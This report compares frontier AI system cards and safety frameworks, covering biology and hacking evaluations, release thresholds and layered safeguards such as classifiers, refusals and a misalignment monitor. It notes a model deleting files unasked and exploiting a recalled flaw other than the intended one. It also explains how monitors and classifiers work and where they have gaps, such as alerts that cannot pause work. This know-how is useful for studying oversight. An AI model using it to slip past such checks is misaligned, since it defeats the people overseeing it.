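# How much frontier AI system cards say about dangerous capabilities and about safeguards

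## What a system card is meant to show

A system card is a public report that an AI developer issues alongside a new model. It covers what the model can do, what could go wrong with it, and what protections the developer has put in place. System cards grew out of model cards, short standard summaries of machine-learning models that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. OpenAI issued a much longer document with GPT-4 in March 2023 and called it a "system card", a name Anthropic also uses. Google still uses "model card" for a short summary, and Google DeepMind puts its full test results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports. In this report, "system card" refers to any of these documents, since they all do roughly the same job.

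Much of a system card has little to do with catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for a product that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, begins with tests for hateful content, invented facts and social bias. It then covers how a malicious web page might hijack the agent, and later covers help with biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Developers may also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and by the end of that month its change log had six entries, including a correction to some medical benchmark scores and a longer statement of what the alignment tests could not establish.

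The pages on severe dangers differ from the rest because they have to follow a separate document, the company's safety framework. This written policy states which capabilities require which protections before the company uses or releases a model.

### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December of that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve describe protections for released models. Nine also set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure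 that makes harm less likely: training a model to refuse, banning accounts, restricting access, or guarding the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.)

Each of the three leading companies has its own vocabulary for this, and the words do not line up.

Anthropic began with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which now refer to sets of protections but in the first version of its policy also referred to classes of model. ASL-2 is the baseline, with trained refusals and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL labels for protections already in use but no longer defines future levels by a list of controls, which Anthropic had come to find too rigid. It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each capability threshold.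 Two of those thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means a model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

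The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 version added lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. "Critical" is therefore the upper of two levels at both Google and OpenAI, but Google's Critical level for biology is defined more like OpenAI's High than OpenAI's Critical.

| Company | Level | What a model at this level could do in biology or chemistry | What the level requires |
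|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a known weapon with catastrophic potential | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
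| OpenAI | High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release, and security controls |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the whole production cycle without people | Safeguards during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | An assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards |
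| Google DeepMind | Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same assessment plus a safety case, and stronger security for the weights |

### The release rule

Under the different names there is one argument for release, and it has two branches. A company may release a model if the model's capability is below the threshold, or if its safeguards are sufficient for the capability it has. Write C for the model's capability, T for the threshold, S for the strength of the safeguards and R(C) for the strength that a model of capability C requires. The rule is then:

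release is acceptable if C < T, or if S ≥ R(C).

The letters are only shorthand, since no framework puts numbers on S or R. But they show that the required strength of safeguards depends on the model's capability, so safeguards that were sufficient for one model may be insufficient for a more capable successor, even if they are just as strong as before.

Google DeepMind states a rule close to this one. If an assessment finds that a model has reached no threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed for a severe scenario. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable if safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and the model's weights are adequately secured. Security matters because someone who steals the weights can remove the trained refusals and has no reason to run the filters.

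For the second branch, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This requirement applies before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability.

Anthropic's current policy fits the rule more loosely. Until February 2026, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. The policy also calls for an explanation of why a model's benefits justify the remaining risks, so whether safeguards are "sufficient" now depends more on that trade-off.

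R also depends partly on competitors in the other two frameworks. Google DeepMind may count it in a model's favour that a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since another model with the same capabilities adds little risk. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its own protections stay stronger than the rival's.

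### When a company cannot rule the threshold out

The first branch requires a company to show that a model falls short of something. In mid-2025, two companies could not show this, or could not show it in time, and went ahead on the second branch.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, the first of its models to get them. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that was at the ASL-3 threshold or that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had shown that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but had not yet shown this for Opus 4. It kept open the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

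OpenAI did much the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small gains could together push a model over it. The same card placed the agent below High in cybersecurity. The rule applies to each threshold separately, so the safety case in one system card can rest on safeguards for biology and on lack of ability for cybersecurity.

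Both decisions were cautious, and they brought in protections earlier than waiting for proof would have. They also made the case for release depend on the quality of the safeguards. Once a company stops claiming that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a precise measurement of the model's ability no longer decides whether release is acceptable.

This has since become the usual situation in biology. Explaining the rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. In a note of the same month on the automation of AI research,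 Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

The same uncertainty now applies to the next threshold, CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged it short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the company added protections against both dangers, although it judged that only CB-1 applied. The post suggests intermediate warning levels so that outsiders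 can follow decisions made between thresholds. That seems a fair request, because a company that acts as if a model has crossed a threshold while concluding that it hasn't gives readers mixed signals about which branch it is relying on.

Sometimes a developer resolves the doubt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, and then judged them sufficient. It released Astra two days later. Because OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked Critical hacking ability, the case for that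 release rests wholly on the claim that the safeguards are good enough.

### Design, effectiveness and sufficiency

That claim has three parts that are easy to confuse: design, effectiveness and sufficiency. For example, the manufacturer of a child-resistant medicine cap makes a design claim when it says the cap must be pushed down and then turned. It makes an effectiveness claim when it reports that nine in ten children failed to open the bottle in five minutes. Whether the cap is good enough for the product is a question of sufficiency, which the test does not settle. Stopping nine in ten children may be enough for vitamin C but far too few for opioids. Sufficiency also depends on how many homes will have the bottle and how long a child is likely to be alone with it.

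The ChatGPT agent card contains all three. On design, OpenAI describes a fast classifier (a separate model that flags or blocks text) that picks out conversations about biology. These go to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether an answer may reach the user. On effectiveness, the card reports that the reasoning model caught about 84 percent of harmful cases (its recall) in a set of deliberately difficult examples. On sufficiency, it reports an internal finding that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimize the risk.

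The finding does not follow from the 84 percent alone. It also depends on the other layers of protection and on assumptions about the attacker. OpenAI assumes an attacker would need to keep probing the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice and ban the account. If that is right, a filter that misses one hard case in six may be tolerable, but it may not be if an attacker needs only a few answers. A card can thus describe the design and test results in detail and still leave its readers unable to check the conclusion, because whether safeguards are effective enough depends on assumptions about attackers, the scale of the release and the harm at stake.

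### The reports behind the card

OpenAI takes that step in internal documents. Its framework requires two such documents, and both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments.

The Capabilities Report covers the first branch. Every model under the framework goes through a set of automated tests before release. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The report compiles the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group may then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts. The framework calls for a judgement based on all the available evidence, so the scores alone do not determine the decision.

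The Safeguards Report deals with the second branch. OpenAI's staff first work out the ways in which severe harm could come about in the planned release. They match safeguards to each, and for each safeguard they choose a way of measuring how well it works and a level that it has to reach. The report should then contain:

- the routes to severe harm, each with the safeguards and security controls that address it
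- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any notable limitations in the information

The group weighs this against the model's capability, the harm in question and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence of how well the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

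Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024, which OpenAI acknowledges as a precedent. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required public Risk Reports every three to six months, rather than with each model. These reports should cover capabilities, safeguards and the overall level of risk together. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for any model that reaches a Critical level. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews it before release.

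For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each area and its reasoning for the release decision. For models beyond the High threshold, it also commits to publishing "information about safeguards", but does not specify whether this includes test results. It may redact or summarize any of this material to protect safety or intellectual property. The ChatGPT agent card, for example, describes its section on biological safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for disclosure, such as information useful to attackers. The Safety Advisory Group had the internal report when it found the safeguards sufficient.

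## How capability findings are reported

People outside OpenAI do not see the Capabilities Report. They get the system card's account of the tests, which range from multiple-choice questions to attacks on real browsers. A capability finding is a reported result about what a model can do in a dangerous domain such as biology or hacking. To judge one, a reader needs to know:

- what ability the test measures, and how that ability bears on a real threat
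- how many questions or tasks it contains
- the conditions: which version of the model, which tools, how many attempts, safeguards on or off
- how people or earlier models do on the same test
- what score would have changed the company's decision
- what the model scored
- how much the score might vary if the company ran the test again
- whether anyone outside the company has tested the same ability

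For one of the biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gave the model 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each one describes a laboratory scenario, followed by four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set the warning score, which it calls an "indicative threshold", at 31 percent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.78 percent.

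Astra also refused some of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound, which raises the score to 63.11 percent. SecureBio ran the test itself on a pre-release version, excluded refusals, and got 57.8 percent. All three scores are far above 31 percent, so the choice among them matters little here.

Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level in biology, and OpenAI treats the model as High. OpenAI does not say whether passing two would have been enough.

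The thresholds for the Critical level are less well supported. In one test, Astra predicts how small mutations change the behaviour of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It concedes that choosing the number was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold, but readers have little basis for judging whether 0.60 is the right threshold.

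### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a checklist after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model's best work, for example through better prompts, more tools or more computing time. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

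STREAM grades only the reporting, so a bad test can score well if the company describes it fully. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled the differences. The companies had a chance to object. All three researchers helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably score some items differently.

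Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Each company also left out things that another had included. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. These omissions look easy to fix, since each company can copy what a competitor already publishes.

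Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none printed a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but without an example, a reader cannot tell whether they require recalling facts or planning.

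Seemingly minor details of method can also hide real progress. OpenAI's o3 report used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version had probably become too easy to show the difference between them.

The Astra card improves on this because OpenAI now uses the harder version and prints its indicative thresholds for biology, which Reed and colleagues had urged it to share more publicly. Their comparison is therefore best read as a description of reporting in spring 2025. It also covers only chemistry and biology, and it leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps real people.

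### A perfect score on ExploitBench

In cybersecurity, the Astra card reports a score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test conditions make the score less simple than it looks. All 41 flaws come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the change that fixed it, and standard debugging tools, but no example of an attack.

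The grading has 16 steps in five tiers, which roughly follow the course of a real attack. The model first has to reach the faulty code and then make it crash or misbehave. Next it builds basic tools inside V8, such as one that reads and writes a limited stretch of memory, and extends them until it can read and write anywhere in the program's memory. At the top of the scale, it takes control of the program and runs code of its choosing, which is called arbitrary code execution.

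The model gets five attempts at each flaw. Write k for the number of different steps it completes on a flaw across all five attempts. Its score s for that flaw is then:

s = 1 if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution; otherwise s = k/16.

The benchmark score is the average of s over the 41 flaws. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 78.5 percent for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

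Under the scoring rule, Astra's result means that it reached the top at least once on every flaw, but it may not do so every time. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts on each flaw, and the attempts are independent, it will earn full credit for a given flaw about 97 percent of the time and have roughly a one in four chance of a perfect score on the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also warns that the score may be inflated because these old flaws may have been in Astra's training data (contamination). In one task, Astra had the description and the fix for a flaw from 2023 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 869 tasks, guards against this by using a second model to check that the attack used the intended flaw. Astra solved 42.4 percent of those tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved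 30.3 percent.

To get around contamination, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

| | ExploitBench | OpenAI's version, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 older ones | 20 recent ones, all of high severity |
| What earns credit | Best result from five attempts, with partial credit for steps | Arbitrary code execution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% in the system card, 39.0% in the launch post |
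| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on the run |
| Main caveat | Astra may remember the flaws | Some of the flaws may not allow a full attack |

Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100 to 31.5 percent, because the two scores measure different things. The 31.5 percent cannot be the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once, since 31.5 percent of 20 flaws is 6.3 flaws. It is probably an average over repeated attempts, which is a harsher measure than the best of five. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and if some of them cannot lead to arbitrary code execution, a score of 100 percent was never possible. The lower score does not mean that Astra is weak, since it found and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) during this test.

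The two figures for Astra are harder to explain. OpenAI published 39.0 percent on 3 September and added 31.5 percent to the card on 22 September, in an appendix about two smaller models. Neither document explains the difference. The settings may have changed, though this is only a guess. OpenAI noted on 1 September that the results it was then showing reflected Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders looser restrictions, whereas the launch post describes Astra's ExploitBench run as having no production safeguards.

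The comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depends on which Sol score is used. OpenAI says in a footnote to the launch post that Sol scored 5.5 percent because of a 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score in the launch post is seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one.

### The evidence for Critical

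None of these percentages shows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no indicative threshold for ExploitBench. To be Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish. ExploitBench cannot establish either ability because it is built on known flaws.

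The more direct evidence comes from exercises that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with web access and up to 64 copies of itself to help. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it took at most 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI's disclosure of the flaw in the first browser result matters because the 29-hour figure alone would have described a success against a weaker target.

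Outside testing supports the size of the jump but not quite the same conclusion. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. On ten longer attacks that require many steps, Astra completed nine at least once and Sol completed six. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

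OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat two hardened targets, while Irregular saw it defeat none. Two is also weak support for "many". The budgets may have differed, and rating a model as more dangerous than the tests strictly prove errs on the side of safety. Still, the classification clearly rests on judgement as well as scores, and readers can see this only because OpenAI published Irregular's result, which fits poorly with its own.

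How much weight Irregular's result deserves depends partly on its access to the model and its ties to the developer. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for reporting this context: who the testers are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The Astra card likewise mentions that Irregular worked in isolated environments without internet access, but not how long Irregular had the model or who paid for the work.

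### Findings from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a biology exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems and graders marked their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. A team of phage experts wrote the best report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on the phage problem, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

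This is closer to real weapons research than a set of virology questions. Anthropic also describes how the model fails, not just how often. It overrates the novelty of small variations and cites papers that are only loosely relevant. But the 15 days and the 13 out of 16 are people's estimates of what they would have managed without the model. The unclear threshold is a larger problem. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons, but complains that outsiders can't tell what result would have crossed it. Critics can at least dispute OpenAI's 0.60 threshold for the protein test, which may be poorly chosen.

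Google's reporting has been weakest on comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company plotted the model's chemistry and biology scores only against those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more alarming than an improvement over earlier Gemini models. They acknowledge that their chart is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

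Google DeepMind explains in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro how it decides which abilities to worry about. Staff looked for scenarios in which the model could help an attacker enough to cause severe additional harm, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. The company calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to set priorities. This is useful background for a test score, but it cannot replace a human baseline, which would show how the model compares with the people whose skills it might supply.

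### Missing thresholds, refusals and unpatched flaws

Some findings include nearly everything on the list except the threshold that links them to a decision. To test whether Astra could speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent, which matches 32 of the 41. OpenAI places this below its indicative threshold for High but does not give the threshold, so Astra could have missed it by anywhere from one bug to nine. The later appendix, however, describes Astra's result on the same test as below the *Critical* threshold.

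The missing number matters more for AI self-improvement than it would for biology or cybersecurity, because self-improvement is the only area where the case for releasing Astra still depends on the model being below the threshold.

Refusals also make test scores hard to interpret, because a score then reflects both a model's ability and its willingness to answer. OpenAI has a set of 60 questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent, but counting its 16 refusals as correct answers raises the score to 90 percent. Its actual ability is presumably somewhere in between, since it would not have got every refused question right. A company that published only the lower figure would be presenting the effect of a safeguard as a lack of ability.

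One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical tests in biology. Such a model does not always score higher. On the protein test it scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reports whichever result is closer to the threshold, which seems the right policy.

Naming the version is especially important for Anthropic's releases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable's are stricter. When OpenAI compared Astra with its rivals, it left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, it used Mythos's results instead of Fable's, which would mainly have measured how often Fable refuses.

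Companies may also withhold details of a cybersecurity finding because publishing them would be unsafe. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, give their detailed configurations, or explain how the attacks worked, because users may not yet have the fixes. For similar reasons, it did not name the software in another internal test, in which Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the flaws only in general terms, such as a memory error in a popular open-source database that let Astra run code on the server.

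These gaps matter less than the missing threshold for AI research. Readers still learn the kind of target, how much help Astra had, how long it took and whether it succeeded. OpenAI says what it is withholding and why, and the reason should no longer apply once users have installed the fixes. In the meantime, the developers of the affected software can check whether the reported flaws are real, because OpenAI sent them its findings.

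## How the design of safeguards is described

OpenAI and Anthropic describe several layers of safeguards, some in enough detail to draw a diagram and others in a sentence or two. If someone asks a frontier model for help with a weapon, the model may refuse. If it answers, a classifier may stop the answer before the user sees it. If the answer gets through, the company may find the conversation later and close the account. Separate protections guard the model's weights against theft.

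### Trained refusals

To teach Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests, OpenAI used invented examples, real conversations and mixtures of the two, built around scenarios in which someone tries to make a weapon. For cybersecurity, it added simulated computer systems in which the model has to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. OpenAI trained the biology refusals separately from the classifiers and the offline checks, so the same request is less likely to defeat them all.

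Astra also has a second, stricter set of refusals, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Astra then declines most dual-use cybersecurity requests (those that could serve attack or defence), which it would normally answer. OpenAI says only that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account, so outsiders can't tell how many users get the stricter version or why.

Anthropic's cards are harder to follow here because they use the word "safeguards" loosely. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. It also describes a separate helpful-only version as having none. But Mythos refused malicious coding requests in Anthropic's tests, so it evidently keeps its trained refusals, and "no safeguards" must mean that the classifiers were off. Readers have to infer this, and it affects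 how they should interpret every score in the card.

### OpenAI's classifiers for Astra

OpenAI checks every conversation with Astra using the same two-stage system as for ChatGPT agent. First, fast topic classifiers look for content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. Some are updated versions of classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier models. Others use Astra's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. If any classifier flags the content, a slower reasoning model checks it.

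A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies the response's category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it has released for applying written policies to text. The reasoner also blocks some things that Astra is not trained to refuse. In biology, these include help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. In cybersecurity, they include large-scale searches for software flaws by users outside OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

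The reasoner sees only what the first stage passes on. If the topic classifiers catch a share r₁ of harmful content, and the reasoner catches a share r₂ of what reaches it, the recall of the two stages together is:

recall = r₁ × r₂

If the two stages catch 95 and 90 percent of the harmful content that reaches them, for example, the whole system catches 85.5 percent. A good reasoner cannot make up for a weak first stage, so readers need the result for the whole system, which is what OpenAI tests.

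For "higher risk use cases", activation classifiers also run while Astra is generating an answer, checking for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they detect one, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

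This description is enough for a reader to follow a request from start to finish, but not to tell how strict the system is, because OpenAI does not publish the full list of threats or the score at which a topic classifier flags something. OpenAI also does not define "higher risk use cases", so a reader cannot tell whether an ordinary ChatGPT conversation gets the extra check.

OpenAI is much more exact about which products its misalignment monitor covers than about where the extra misuse check applies. The monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. It covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and the Responses API, one of the interfaces through which developers build on the model. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same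 time. For some Responses API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work, because nothing links one request to the next. OpenAI also warns that a harmful action may occur before the monitor intervenes.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published two documents about its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an overview of the measures against misuse and theft. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted copy of the internal report on misuse. It covers the threat model, the safeguards, the evidence for them, and the argument that they meet the company's standard. Readers can therefore see Anthropic's actual case apart from the redacted parts, whereas OpenAI gives them a summary.

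The design follows from Anthropic's threat model, which expects an attacker with basic scientific training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such an attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent and that works across many requests without redesign. The classifiers are meant to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, not to block every individual fact. Anthropic gives the example of the chemical formula for sarin, which the protections often block although that is not their purpose.

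To build the classifiers, Anthropic went through three steps:

1. It wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, permissible uses that come close to the threat, and clearly permissible uses.
2. It used the constitution to generate artificial prompts and answers of each kind.
3. It trained language models on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through.

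The middle category is presumably meant to train the classifiers to distinguish ordinary virology from the dangerous kind. The trained classifiers screen both the user's messages and the model's answers as they appear.

The overview leaves out the constitution but refers readers to a research paper for more on the method. The paper is useful for understanding the approach but less reliable as a description of the deployed classifiers. Anthropic discloses that these are smaller than the ones in its large public test, though not by how much, and that it aimed for a lower false positive rate, meaning fewer harmless requests blocked by mistake. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold for using them also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

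By June 2026, Anthropic's design had moved closer to OpenAI's. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's activations across all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language-model classifier. Anthropic's version combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming, in which programs try to defeat the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

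Anthropic also changed what happens after a block. In its apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who use the Messages API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the switch. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and, according to an August 2026 update from Anthropic, is now Opus 5 for biology. With the switch, false alarms are less disruptive, because a biologist with a harmless question still gets an answer. An attacker whose request is flagged gets only the help a less capable model would give. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers nearly always fire.

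Besides weapons and hacking, Fable 5's new classifiers cover work on building frontier AI systems and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic changed the safeguard on AI development within two days of release and rewrote the card to match. A change log records the revision, but the main description covers only the new version.

Anthropic is most precise about the line between allowed and blocked requests in cybersecurity. It states that Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Its separate policy post lists requests that the classifiers should always block, such as help with ransomware, and warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change. Nothing comparable is available for biology, where the 2025 overview mentions only a "narrow range of harmful information". OpenAI's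 few examples on biology are more informative, but they don't define a boundary either.

Google DeepMind's framework is more general. Its 2025 versions list kinds of safeguards the company may use, including safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Because the framework is a policy, it does not specify which of these protect a given Gemini model, or how a request passes from one to the next.

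### Offline detection and account enforcement

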